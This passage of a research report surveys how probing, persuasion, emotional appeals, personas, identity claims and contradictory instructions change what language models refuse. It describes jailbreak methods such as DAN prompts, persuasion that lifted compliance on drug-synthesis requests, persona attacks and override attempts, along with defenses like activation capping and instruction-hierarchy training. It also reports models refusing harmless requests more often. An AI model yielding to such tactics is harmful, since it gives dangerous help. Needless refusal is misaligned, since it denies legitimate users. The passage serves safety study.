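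Other companies read the catalogue more loosely. CrowdStrike's *Introduction to MITRE ATLAS* says that early tactics such as reconnaissance cover how attackers study a model's responses and probe its inputs, which is close to Lakera's usage. Under either reading, the catalogue gives people common names for activities, and naming a stage is not evidence that real attackers usually go through it.

### When attackers have a reason to test first

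The difference between these cases probably depends mostly on how far a failed attempt sets the attacker back. If a refusal only means sending another message, an attacker may as well make the real request and learn from the reply. Testing first makes sense when failure would be a serious setback, or when the attacker won't be able to change the prompt later.

Malware that contains its own prompts is a good example of the second case. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes PROMPTSPY, a hidden program for Android phones that sends Gemini a description of the screen and follows the instructions it gets back. Its author wrote a fixed prompt into the program, including a harmless-sounding persona meant to get past the model's safety filters. The author won't be there to reword the prompt if Gemini refuses, so someone probably tested it beforehand. This is an inference from how the program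 works, and Google doesn't report seeing any such tests.

Malware authors also seem to test their programs against older defences. Google Threat Intelligence Group noticed that a single user had submitted many slightly different samples of another program, HONESTCUE, to VirusTotal, a service that checks files with numerous antivirus products. The user may have wanted to see which products would catch it. Attackers can similarly test an attack on a language model by using a proxy, a stand-in for the target model, without contacting the target. MITRE lists this technique and warns that such preparation is hard to counter because some of it happens offline.

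Agents may make advance testing more common, as Lakera expects. Someone who plants an instruction in a document for a company's agent to read may get only one chance and may never see the reply, but they could practise on their own copy of the same product. The targeted company would have no record of the practice, and the provider would have one only if the copy ran on its servers. UK AISI's automated attack left a very large record with the providers, but its researchers couldn't be banned, and criminals would have had more reason to search elsewhere.

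When people misuse a chat model directly, the evidence suggests that probing and attacking are a single activity, in which each attempt is also a test. The evidence is limited to a few cases that Google chose to publish and interviews with people who meant no harm, but it is better than any published evidence for a distinct first phase. If so, the early warning signs are also different. In Google's clearest case, the useful signal was a plainly dangerous request, followed by the same request with a new excuse. Providers can recognise this more easily than a change of tone, but it gives them less time to respond.

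## Do emotional appeals and role changes alter what a model refuses?

Emotional appeals and role changes can both alter what a model refuses, but the effects vary widely with the model and the wording, and they don't always make the model more likely to comply. Giving the model a character to play has the larger and better-measured effect. The evidence on emotion is harder to interpret because the best-known experiments mix emotional appeals with other kinds of persuasion, such as citing an expert. In the most direct test, emotional wording led two small models to refuse more harmless requests but didn't consistently change how often they refused harmful ones.

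### Flattery and urgency among other kinds of persuasion

Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025), in *Call Me A Jerk*, tested seven principles of persuasion on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. The principles come from the psychologist Robert Cialdini, who took part in the study. The researchers asked the model either to insult the user or to explain how to make lidocaine, a regulated anaesthetic. They paired each persuasive prompt with a control of similar length, tone and context. They ran every prompt 1,000 times, for a total of 28,000 conversations (Schneier on Security, *GPT-4o-mini Falls for Psychological Manipulation*, 2025). The model complied in 33.3% of control conversations and 72.0% of persuasive ones.

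Some of the strongest persuasion had little to do with emotion. Fortune (2025) reports that claiming a famous AI researcher, cited by name, had vouched for the lidocaine request raised compliance from 5% to 95%. Across all seven principles, compliance with that request rose from 38.5% to 76.5%, so this appeal to authority accounts for about a third of the average gain.

A thousand runs give a precise rate for one prompt, but the experiment had only 28 prompts, and another wording of the same principle might have produced a much higher or lower rate. The researchers later added 98,000 conversations with other insults and substances, and *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the effect appeared again.

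Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, repeated the experiment on Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. All three can reason before they answer, and the researchers left this switched on. They asked about six regulated substances and held 500 conversations for every combination of model, substance, principle and version, 126,000 in all. Persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%. These figures include partial answers, on Dolan's account. The averages for each principle were as follows:

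| Principle | What the message adds | Control | With persuasion | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | An expert or official is asking | 25% | 35% | 10 |
| Commitment | The model first answers a milder, related request | 47% | 83% | 36 |
| Liking | Praise | 19% | 26% | 7 |
| Reciprocity | A favour to the model | 24% | 31% | 7 |
| Scarcity | Time pressure | 54% | 63% | 9 |
| Social proof | Other people do this too | 57% | 76% | 19 |
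| Unity | A shared bond, such as family | 23% | 45% | 22 |

Commitment had the largest effect, and without it the average gain falls from 16 points to about 12. Praise and time pressure are the closest to the emotional cues a prober might use, and they added only 7 and 9 points. Even the time pressure was unemotional in the example Meincke and colleagues published, which mentioned a computer system about to restart. Reciprocity relies on a sense of debt, which is related to guilt, but none of the seven principles involves a user who is upset or who blames the model for refusing.

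Unity is partly an emotional appeal and partly a claim about who the user is. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Basic Persuasion Can Bypass AI Safeguards* highlights a case in which Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance rose from 6% to 66% when the person asking was a sister rather than a stranger. Taken alone, this 60-point rise could mislead, because the average rise for unity was 22 points.

The experiment's design also limits what we can conclude from the averages. Meincke and colleagues chose substances for which the models sometimes refused and sometimes complied, so persuasion may have much less effect on requests that a model always refuses. Four of the seven published examples cast the model as a student in both the control and persuasive versions, so part of the study measured persuasion during role-play. The researchers warn against ranking the principles because small changes in wording could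 alter the order.

Crude appeals may backfire. Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan that when newer models detect a persuasion tactic, they do the opposite of what the user wants and "compliance rates plummet." The researchers had to hide the time pressure among dull details so that it wouldn't look artificial. They gave no figures for the failed versions. But if they are right, a sudden turn from calm to desperate is the kind of appeal that a newer model is most likely to detect.

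### The same tactic can help with one model and hurt with another

*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that language models respond uniformly to social pressure, even though the repetition found gains for every principle on all three models. In the door-in-the-face technique, someone makes a large request, is refused, and then makes a smaller one. People are somewhat more likely to grant the smaller request after refusing the larger one.

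In August 2026, Jordan tested whether nine commercial models were more likely to answer a small request after refusing a larger one, using 60 questions that asked for a negative opinion about some institution. Anthropic's Opus 5 answered the smaller request 29.3% of the time when it was asked alone and 65.8% of the time after refusing the larger one. But the same approach lowered compliance from 58.8% to 43.3% with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and from 24.7% to 1.7% with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. It also lowered compliance with Claude Haiku 4.5, which Meincke and colleagues found was more likely to comply when the first request was small.

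These questions were impolite, not dangerous, and when Jordan tried the technique on requests from public test sets that the models had refused, it did no better than asking directly. The technique isn't an emotional appeal, but it shows that a tactic's success with one company's model is poor evidence about another's. A provider would have to test emotional cues on its own models before deciding how much attention to give them.

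### What expressions of feeling do to harmless requests

*EmoRSS* (Miao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to the emotional shift on Lakera's list. The researchers took 512 requests, some harmless and some harmful, and added a first-person statement of feeling before each one, leaving the request itself unchanged. They used six kinds of emotional expression, with several wordings of each, and compared how two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, responded to the plain and emotional versions.

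Both models refused more of the harmless requests when the user expressed emotion. Llama's refusal rate rose from 17.2% to 21.4%. Sometimes the model offered only reassurance and did not answer the question. The results for harmful requests did not change consistently, and Llama complied with none of them, with or without the emotion.

The increase is small, and Miao and colleagues measured it on only half of their requests, so its size is uncertain. They also cite an earlier study in which stress-inducing text made models more likely to comply with harmful requests, so the effect of emotional text may depend on whether it expresses the user's feelings or describes a stressful situation. Still, their result challenges the assumption that emotion mainly weakens safeguards. The model may already be giving less help to distressed users whom a monitoring system might wrongly flag.

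### Emotional appeals in bargaining

Huang, Payne and colleagues at Microsoft found in *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents* that emotional appeals often failed when AI agents bargained with each other. In their test, the seller had ten coffee beans and valued each at $4. The buyer valued each at $8 and had $30 to spend. They had five turns to agree on a price, and any price between $4 and $8 a bean would leave both better off. The researchers counted a sale below $4 a bean as a loss for the seller.

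They then gave the buyer about 30,000 strange strategies, which a model had generated from 2,500 Wikipedia articles. These included invented treaties that capped the price of beans and fake technical limits on what the buyer could pay. Without these strategies, neither side lost money in any of the 1,000 rounds GPT-5 played against itself. When the buyer used the strategies, GPT-5 lost money as the seller in 0.5% of interactions, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 0.2% and the small model Qwen3-4B in 17.1%.

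Huang and colleagues say that aggressive demands and emotional appeals "often fail" where absurd stories succeed, but they give no separate success rate for emotional appeals. The categories also overlap. In one generated strategy the buyer claims to be heartbroken at offering so little, and in others the buyer invents an emergency. The percentages cover the whole collection of strategies, so they don't measure how much better absurdity works than emotion.

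A bad bargain also doesn't mean that a safeguard has failed. A seller is supposed to make deals, and nothing in a model's safety training forbids selling a coffee bean for $3. An agent that accepts this price has done a permitted task badly, whereas a model that explains how to make a controlled drug has done a task it should have declined and may have been trained extensively to decline. An emotional appeal could work in one case and fail in the other.

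Huang and colleagues suggest that models resist familiar pressure because their training data contains many examples of it, whereas a fake treaty about coffee is unfamiliar. This would fit what Meincke and Shapiro say about newer models that notice obvious tactics. The bargaining experiment doesn't test this explanation. If the explanation is right, defenders need the least additional monitoring for the appeals they can most easily imagine.

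### When the model plays a character

A user can change the model's role by asking it to play a character, or change their own by claiming to be someone else. The two methods are easy to confuse, and the first is older. Soon after ChatGPT appeared, users shared "DAN" ("do anything now") prompts, which instructed it to act as an AI without restrictions. *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023) describes how others collected jailbreak prompts from Twitter, Reddit and Discord to use as tests.

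Personas still make a large difference for some models. *PersonaHate* (2026) describes an attempt to generate hate speech for research. Each model received 3,400 direct requests and 3,400 requests to write from the viewpoint of a given persona. GPT-4o mini refused 96.2% of the direct requests but only 29.5% of those with a persona. Gemini 2.5 Flash's refusal rate fell from 100% to 79.9%, and Claude 3 Haiku's fell from 100% to 87.7%.

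The fall for GPT-4o mini is too large to be a measurement error. The smaller changes are less certain, because the researchers detected refusals by searching for common phrases such as "I cannot". A model playing a character might refuse in that character's voice, and the search would miss it. All three models are also older ones.

The choice of character matters too. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher et al., 2026) tested three open models with an existing set of attacks that assign personas likely to go along with harmful requests. Depending on the model, between 65.3% and 88.5% of the attacks produced a harmful answer, compared with between 0.5% and 4.5% for the same questions without a persona. These personas were chosen for the purpose, and a request to answer as a pirate would presumably have far less effect.

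### When the user claims an identity

Claims about the user have a less predictable effect. The actor who told Gemini about a hacking competition got help after a refusal, but honest users may be refused more often when they explain themselves. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 legitimate requests from an American competition in which students defend computer systems against professional attackers. The three models tested, all from 2024, refused 21.8% of the requests that mentioned the user's authorisation or role and 11.6% of the others.

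Students might have been more likely to mention their authorisation when asking for something sensitive, which would produce the same pattern even if the models ignored the claim. To check this, Campbell and colleagues rewrote the requests that mentioned authorisation to leave it out. The refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%, so the claim itself seems to have caused much of the difference, although rewriting can change other things too. The researchers suspect that the models had learned to associate such claims with attackers who lie about their jobs. Their count of refusals includes vague answers that avoid the useful details, as well as outright refusals.

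In *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer*, Abbas and Xu (2026) told five models that the user had helped develop them, and all five said they couldn't confirm this. Abbas and Xu then asked each model to devise a test that would identify a real developer. Claude refused. ChatGPT wrote questions but said correct answers would show knowledge, not identity. Versions of Qwen, Mistral and Llama wrote a test, marked the answers and accepted the user as a developer, although the answers drew on public technical information. Believing such a claim doesn't necessarily mean a model will act on it.

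Accepting the user's new status didn't lead the models to grant new privileges. Qwen and Mistral replied that the status gave no access to private information and no exemption from their rules. These are only the models' own statements, but Llama also kept refusing actual requests for passwords, keys and server details. Abbas and Xu's study was small, used one scripted sequence, and tested requests for internal information rather than ordinary forbidden content such as malware. It still shows that a prober can get a model to reply "verified" without changing what it refuses.

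### Changes partway through a conversation

Lakera's cue is an abrupt change of role, and none of these studies isolates the effect of the abruptness. A study would need to compare a role present from the first message with the same role introduced later, with the conversation otherwise identical. Comparing a fresh chat with a long one would mix the effect of the role with the effect of the earlier messages.

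Earlier messages alone can substantially change how often a model complies. In one part of his experiment, Jordan asked a harmless factual question before the request he was testing, and all nine models complied with the request less often. Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance fell from 29.8% to 0.3%, and Opus 5's from 29.3% to 10.8%. But in Meincke and colleagues' study, first making a milder request about a similar substance increased compliance. The effect evidently depends on the content of the earlier exchange, so a prober who changes role in the tenth message can't easily tell whether the role or the first nine messages changed the answer.

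### The Assistant Axis

The most detailed explanation of why playing a character affects what a model refuses comes from Lu and colleagues, who looked inside three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B). As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations, which researchers can treat as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Some directions in this space correspond to recognisable features of the model's behaviour.

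To find a direction connected with character, Lu and colleagues chose 275 roles, from consultants and lawyers to ghosts and pirates. They wrote five system prompts for each role and 240 questions shared by all the roles, so each model gave 1,200 answers per role. Another model checked whether the answers expressed the role, and the researchers dropped those that didn't. They then averaged the activations for each role to get its position in the space. They also found the model's average position when it behaved normally.

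Next they looked for the direction along which the roles differed most. In all three models, fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts lay at one end, and roles such as evaluator or consultant lay at the other. The model's normal behaviour was close to the evaluator end. So they defined the Assistant Axis as the average position of normal answers minus the average position of role-playing answers. A high value on this axis means the model is behaving much as it normally does.

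To test whether the direction influenced behaviour or was only a by-product of role-play, the researchers changed the activations directly while the models were answering. When they pushed the models towards the Assistant end, persona attacks produced fewer harmful answers. The models usually continued the conversation and offered something harmless, and outright refusals rose only slightly. When they pushed the other way, the models more readily claimed to be somebody else, and Qwen would invent a birthplace and years of work experience.

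Another experiment tested whether a role in one exchange affects the next. Qwen first answered an unrelated question in a given role, and then received a harmful one. The further the first answer was from the Assistant end, the more often the second answer was harmful. The correlation was moderate, between 0.39 and 0.52. The particular role also mattered, since an angel and a demon were about equally far from the Assistant but the demon gave more harmful answers. Distance from the usual character therefore seems to make harmful answers more likely without guaranteeing them.

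### Limiting the movement

If moving away from the Assistant makes harmful answers more likely, a provider might be able to stop the movement. Lu and colleagues tried this with a method that they call activation capping. It sets a floor for the model's position on the axis and leaves everything above the floor alone. The rule for one layer is:

new activations = *h* − *v* × min(*h*·*v* − *τ*, 0)

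*h* is the original activations, *v* is the axis (with a length of one), *h*·*v* is the model's position along the axis, and *τ* is the floor. Suppose the floor is 5. If the model's position is 7, the minimum of 2 and 0 is 0, so nothing changes. If its position is 3, the minimum of −2 and 0 is −2, so the rule adds enough of the axis to bring the position up to 5.

The researchers set the floor at the 25th percentile of positions in their collection of normal and role-playing answers, which was close to the average for normal answers. They applied it to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. Harmful answers to the persona attacks fell by nearly 60%, and the models' scores on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not drop.

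That is a large reduction, but given the original success rates, roughly a quarter to a third of the attacks would still work. Lu and colleagues chose the settings that did best on these same tests, so the results may be somewhat weaker on new ones. None of the three models was among the most capable, and none used reasoning. The method also requires access to a model's activations, which a provider has but a business that rents the model usually doesn't.

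*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) also separates the persona from the refusal, in models built differently from the transformers behind most chatbots. It reports that 38.0% of role-play attacks still worked when researchers strengthened only the direction associated with refusal, and 17.5% worked when they also suppressed the persona. The persona pushed these models away from refusal, but it didn't do so in the two transformers the researchers examined, so the remedy may not carry over to ordinary chatbots.

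### Does emotion work the same way?

Emotional conversations can move a model along the same axis as playing a role does. Lu and colleagues had other AI models play users in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. The tested models stayed near the Assistant end of the axis when they helped with code or writing, but moved away from it when the user was working through emotional problems or pressing the model about its own nature. The messages associated with the largest shifts included disclosures of vulnerability, demands that the model describe its inner experience, and requests for writing in a particular voice.

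The axis could therefore plausibly explain both cues, but the evidence for emotion is incomplete. In the emotional conversations that the researchers describe in detail, the model did harm by encouraging the user to withdraw from other people or by missing signs of suicidal thoughts, but it didn't give information that it would normally refuse. The experiment that linked distance from the Assistant to answering forbidden questions began with roles rather than emotional disclosures. Researchers would still need to make a forbidden request after both emotional and calm conversations and compare the responses.

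There is reason to expect the effect to fade, because a model's position depended mostly on the latest user message, whose content accounted for between 53% and 77% of the variation. Practical questions tended to bring the model back towards the Assistant. In one example, Qwen played a broker of inside information and answered several unethical questions. The user then asked for ordinary explanations, and Qwen moved back. When the user next asked about obtaining a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the reruns. So if a prober expresses distress and then plainly asks for instructions, the request itself might restore the model's usual behaviour.

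A competing explanation is that emotion affects refusals more directly. In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) located two directions inside small open models, one for how pleasant an emotion is and one for how intense it is. Pushing Llama 3.1-8B towards greater intensity cut its refusals on a set of harmful requests from 87% to 5%. Pushing it towards lower intensity raised its refusals on a set that tests for excessive caution from 8% to 86%. They propose that words typical of refusals, such as "sorry", and words typical of compliance, such as "sure", lie in different emotional regions. Moving the model towards one region makes that region's words more likely, and the first few words can determine the rest of the answer.

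But the researchers produced these changes by altering the model's activations directly, at strengths they chose. A user can only send text, and can't be sure how it will change those activations. In two of the same models, Miao and colleagues found that emotional statements moved harmless requests towards refusal. The two findings are compatible, since a sad or anxious message doesn't necessarily push a model towards high intensity. Together they suggest that emotion and refusal are connected inside these models, but they don't support a general rule that models refuse emotional users less often.

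Meincke and colleagues suggest a broader explanation, in which models learn from human writing that people defer to experts and do favours for relatives, and learn from human feedback to be agreeable. This fits well with an observation Meincke and Shapiro shared with Dolan. Citing a survey of people made a model more likely to comply, but citing a survey of AIs had no effect. Their explanation covers where such habits might come from, while researchers studying activations try to explain how the habits operate. Both could be right, since a model could have learned to associate kindness with concessions and still express that association through a change of character.

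### When the context ought to change the answer

A changed answer does not always mean that a safeguard has failed. A good pharmacist would answer a calm question about an overdose differently from the same question asked by someone in despair. A model that gave the same reply to both would fail to account for the despair, which is the most important part of the second message.

A useful test is whether the added context, if true, would justify a different answer. Praise fails this test because a user's appreciation of a model's clear explanations has no bearing on whether it should explain how to make a controlled drug. Even the 7-point effect in Meincke and colleagues' study is therefore improper sensitivity. The extra refusals that Miao and colleagues found are also improper, because the requests were harmless with or without the emotion and the user still needed an answer.

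A user's distress justifies a change in what a model refuses when it alters the risk. For example, Anthropic tells Claude to withhold information that a distressed person could use for self-harm. Distress may also justify a change in tone without changing the decision. *PsychoSafe* (2026) describes refusals that acknowledge what the user needs and suggest something constructive. Its prompt improved the rated quality of refusals by 28.1% over a generic prompt, and the models still refused. The wording of the two kinds of refusal differs greatly, but an attacker gains nothing from the difference.

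Role-play also requires distinguishing manner from content. A model can reasonably write a cruel-sounding villain for a novelist, but working instructions for a weapon are just as usable when the villain recites them. Jordan found that the content of a request could matter far more than the approach. When he rewrote 265 refused requests for usable material as requests for an explanation of the same subject, the models answered 263 of them every time. Most people would consider this change appropriate, because the user was now asking for something different.

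Operators can also say in advance what a role should leave unchanged. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025) found that models that readily admit to being AI do so less often when instructed to act as a human professional. When explicitly permitted to disclose that they were AI, they did so more often and still kept the professional role. This finding concerns honesty, not refusal, but an operator could similarly state that a character must keep to the usual limits on dangerous content.

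Claims of authorisation are the hardest case because they are often relevant but nearly always easy to fake. Campbell and colleagues argue that models should take a defender's role into account, and that treating it as a sign of deceit harms the people who protect computer systems. Abbas and Xu argue that proof of identity has to come from outside the conversation, such as from a login the application has checked. A provider can satisfy both positions by verifying security professionals once and giving their accounts wider access, so that access doesn't depend on how convincingly someone describes their job.

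When nobody can verify a user's claim about their role, the provider has to consider everyone who might plausibly make that claim. If someone says they are a nurse and asks for the maximum safe dose of a common painkiller, the model should answer, because the information is useful to nurses and does little harm if the claim is false. If the same person asks how to make a pathogen spread more easily, the claim should make no difference, because one liar among thousands of honest nurses could do more harm than the rest could prevent.

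## Do contradictory instructions and irregular formatting alter what a model refuses?

Contradictory instructions can make a model break an operator's rules, but the best models of 2026 do this much less often than those of 2024. It is less clear that contradictions weaken the refusals a model learns in training, because most tests use harmless conflicts, such as two demands about which language to reply in. Formatting that disguises where an instruction came from has a modest effect on average. Rewording a harmless request may also change whether a model refuses it, although the main study can't separate the effect of wording from chance.

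### Why conflicts are hard for a model

A language model receives the operator's system prompt, the user's message and any document it opens as one sequence of text. A word processor, by contrast, keeps its instructions separate from its data, so it does not carry out a sentence typed into a letter. Special markers within the model's sequence show where each part begins and what kind of source it came from. The model has to learn from examples how much weight to give each part, because nothing in its basic design forces it to favor one over another.

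Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Instruction Hierarchy* that models often treated an operator's instructions and a stranger's text as equally important, like a computer that runs every program with full privileges. Their remedy was to train models to rank the system prompt above the user, and the user above text returned by tools, such as search results. OpenAI, where they worked, later separated its own instructions from those of developers who build on its models, making four levels.

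The ranking matters only when instructions conflict. In one of Wallace and colleagues' examples, an operator sets up a chatbot to sell cars. If a user asks it to speak Spanish, it should, because that is compatible with selling cars. If the user tells it to ignore its instructions and sell a car for $1, it should carry on as if the user hadn't asked. It should refuse only when it can't sensibly continue.

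### A conflict over language

Suppose a museum tells its assistant to reply only in French, and a visitor writes, "When do you close? Answer in English, in one sentence." Under the hierarchy, the model should ignore the demand for English but follow the rest, giving the closing time in one French sentence. Refusing the whole request would needlessly leave the visitor without an answer.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, express the rule mathematically. The model starts with every possible reply and works down from the highest-ranked source. If *B* is the set of replies still allowed and *C* is the set that the next source would accept, then:

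new *B* = *B* ∩ *C* if the two sets share any replies, and otherwise *B* stays the same

The museum's instruction allows only French replies, but the visitor would accept only English ones. The two sets of acceptable replies don't overlap, so applying the formula literally would discard the visitor's whole message, including the question. Guo and colleagues say that the model should ignore only the conflicting instructions, so it makes more sense to apply the rule to each instruction separately. The model must then work out which parts of a message conflict.

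The model also has to guess how strictly the operator meant the rule. The museum may have chosen French only because most of its visitors speak it, in which case an English reply would have been better for everyone. An operator can avoid this problem by saying whether users may change the language.

### What the 2025 tests found

Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) used almost exactly this conflict in *Control Illusion*. They took 100 ordinary writing tasks, such as a blog post about a trip to Japan, and added six pairs of incompatible demands, such as English or French, capitals or lower case, and long or short. They used each pair twice per task so that each demand ranked higher once, which gave 1,200 test items. A program could check every reply, so they didn't need another model to judge them.

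The six models followed a single demand between 74.8% and 90.8% of the time. When the system prompt contained one demand and the user's message contained the opposite, they followed only the system prompt in 9.6% to 45.8% of cases, on average. GPT-4o did so in 40.8%. Telling it to always follow the system prompt's demand raised its score on the simplest version of the test from 47.0% to 63.8%. Models seldom pointed out the conflict, and even when GPT-4o did, it followed the system prompt's demand less than half the time.

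*IHEval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on nine tasks with 3,538 examples. It also ran each task as a single ordinary message, without conflicting instructions, to measure the effect of the conflict. GPT-4o's score fell from 91.9 without conflict to 70.0 with it, and Llama 3.1 70B's from 92.3 to 14.0. The best open model, Qwen-2 72B, scored 47.8 with conflicting instructions.

GPT-4o scored 49.5 when a user contradicted a formatting rule in a single exchange, but 91.2 when a user tried to trick it into granting access without the right password. So a model that gives in to a user on formatting may still protect a password fairly well. Claude 3 Sonnet, however, scored only 46.6 on the password task.

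Both tests also define success strictly. Geng and colleagues gave no credit for a reply in both languages, and Zhang and colleagues marked models down for answering both instructions or asking which one to follow. A museum might be happy with these replies. Some of the replies that lowered the scores were therefore reasonable attempts to satisfy two people at once.

### Newer models do better, but not all of them

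The most recent large comparison comes from three researchers at HiddenLayer, a company that sells security for AI systems. McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), in *IH-Benchmark*, tested 32 configurations of models on 2,323 conflicts, five times each. In some conflicts the user contradicted the system prompt. In others the user made an innocent request, and the contradictory instruction was in text that a tool returned, such as an email or a product description. The table gives the percentage of conflicts in which a model kept to the higher-ranked instruction:

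| Model | System prompt against user | User against tool text | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, medium reasoning | 98.3 | 97.2 | 97.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 97.5 | 97.0 | 97.2 |
| GPT-5.2, medium reasoning | 90.8 | 89.3 | 90.0 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 94.0 | 81.2 | 87.6 |
| Grok 4.20, with reasoning | 92.7 | 61.2 | 76.9 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7 | 61.7 | 73.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1 | 33.7 | 52.4 |
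| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4 | 5.4 | 32.9 |

OpenAI's models have improved since GPT-4o, and Anthropic's recent models do about as well. But several newer models do worse than GPT-4o, so the improvement depends on how a company trains its models and not just on their age. Letting a model reason before it answers also helps. GPT-5.4 gained about ten points this way, and Grok 4.20 gained more than fourteen. The comparison doesn't include the newest models, such as GPT-6 Astra.

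GPT-4o's scores show why results from different tests aren't comparable. It prioritized the system prompt in about 41% of Geng and colleagues' conflicts and about 86% of McCauley and colleagues'. Comparing GPT-5.4's 98% with the 41% would greatly exaggerate the progress.

How well models follow the operator also depends on the kind of rule. Across all 32 configurations, models kept to the operator's limits on topics and opinions in 93.8% of conflicts, but obeyed a ban on using any tools in only 53.2%. When the contradictory instruction came from a tool, models protected information in 80.3% of conflicts but preserved the form of the reply in only 49.8%, their lowest rate for any kind of rule. A prober who gets a model to switch languages has therefore learned rather little about whether it would reveal a customer's details.

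Open contradiction was also slightly less effective than an ordinary-looking request that conflicted with the operator's rule. Models kept the rule in 85.8% of cases when the user directly asked them to break it, and in 83.1% when the conflict was indirect. For instance, a user might innocently ask for a couple of examples when the operator has banned the word "example". The difference is small and a few models showed the reverse, but the result gives little reason to treat contradictory instructions as an especially dangerous sign.

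Operators can improve obedience by stating a rule more firmly in the system prompt and telling the model to ignore attempts to override it. These changes raised average obedience from 78.3% to 93.2%. When the prompt also required a particular refusal, the score fell to 85.0%. Models then had to meet both requirements to pass, so the lower score doesn't mean that they broke the original rule more often.

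### How companies train the hierarchy

Wallace and colleagues made two kinds of training examples. For compatible instructions, they split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts and placed the parts at different levels. The model learned to reply as if it had received the whole request at once. For conflicting instructions, it learned to reply as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one. In one example, the system prompt asks for the main verbs in a text, and the text contains an order to become a greeting bot and output a greeting. The correct answer is "are, output", because the model should treat the order as more text to analyse.

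This method improved GPT-3.5 Turbo's defence against system prompt extraction by 63% and its resistance to jailbreaks by more than 30%, even though the training included no jailbreaks. The model also began to refuse or ignore some harmless requests.

Guo and colleagues tried to avoid that side effect when they trained OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini. In their method, an attacking model writes a lower-ranked message, tests it on the model being trained, and revises it based on the result. A short program then checks whether the final reply obeyed the higher-ranked rule. The tasks are easy, such as avoiding a certain word, so that failures reflect how the model prioritizes instructions. The attacking model is an adaptive prober, and OpenAI uses what it finds to strengthen the target.

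On 16 tests, the average score rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. The researchers also paid 127 people to attack the models, with a bonus for success. The attackers succeeded in 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the retrained one, although they made more attempts per task against the retrained model. However, people liked the retrained model's replies somewhat less.

To discourage unnecessary refusals, Guo and colleagues included in training harmless requests that an attacker had rewritten to look forbidden, and counted a refusal as a failure. Without these examples, the model's safety score rose from 95.7% to 97.4%, but its helpfulness score fell from 77.3% to 61.3%. So a company that trains a model only to resist conflicting instructions may make it much less useful for very little extra safety.

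More recent work aims for better training examples and rankings with more levels. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) describes how to build training examples from two text-processing instructions by running a program for each to produce both possible responses. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) criticises existing rankings for relying on a few labels, such as "system" and "user", that developers fix during training. An agent may read a manager's email, a company manual and a stranger's web page, which all arrive as tool text but deserve different amounts of trust. According to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), no earlier published method trained more than three or four levels.

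### Operators' rules and trained refusals

Most of these tests measure whether a model keeps to a rule written in the conversation. A model's refusal to help with a weapon usually comes from training, so there may be no written rule for the user to contradict. Wallace and colleagues note that jailbreaks often don't conflict with any earlier instruction. McCauley and colleagues deliberately used mostly harmless conflicts so that safety training wouldn't affect their results. Their scores are good evidence about whether an airline assistant will discuss only flights, but weak evidence about whether a model will refuse to help with malware.

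The best evidence of a connection comes from Guo and colleagues, who compared GPT-5-Mini with a retrained version. They put a safety policy in the system prompt and tested both models on difficult conversations about subjects such as harassment and personal data. The retrained model behaved unsafely in 0.7% of cases, compared with 6.6% for the original, and was no less helpful. The researchers think this is because a forbidden request conflicts with the policy, which ranks higher, and the retrained model is better at resolving such conflicts.

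This was OpenAI's test of its own model, and the users weren't necessarily giving contradictory instructions. It suggests that a model with written safety rules refuses more reliably when it follows the priority order of its instructions more closely. It doesn't show how often a contradictory message would get a model without a written policy to give forbidden help. To measure that, researchers would need to compare refusal rates for the same harmful request with and without a contradiction.

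### Contradictions within one message

If a user asks for a reply in English and then, two lines later, in French, both instructions come from the same person, who is entitled to change their mind. The user hasn't challenged the operator, and the hierarchy can't settle which instruction to follow. Under the policy that Guo and colleagues gave to a monitoring model, the later instruction replaces the earlier one.

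Models may instead follow their own habits. Geng and colleagues included a condition in which both demands were in the user's message, and calculated a bias score:

bias = (*a* − *b*) / (*a* + *b*)

Here *a* and *b* are the shares of replies that satisfy each demand, averaged over both orders. If 60% of replies were in English, 20% were in French, and the rest mixed the two, the bias would be 0.5 towards English. A score of 0 would mean no preference. They report that models strongly prefer some kinds of demand, and still do so when the system prompt gives the other demand priority.

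A prober who sends a self-contradictory message may therefore learn only that the model defaults to English. The reply doesn't show whether the user can override the operator, let alone what the model refuses. A clearer test would put one instruction in the system prompt and the conflicting one in the user message, but users of a finished product normally can't write the system prompt and may not know what it contains.

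Ideally, contradictory instructions would not change what a model refuses. If a message asks for something forbidden and also asks the model to be safe, the model should decide based on what it would have to provide. When both options are harmless, it can pick one or ask for clarification.

### How formatting changes what the model receives

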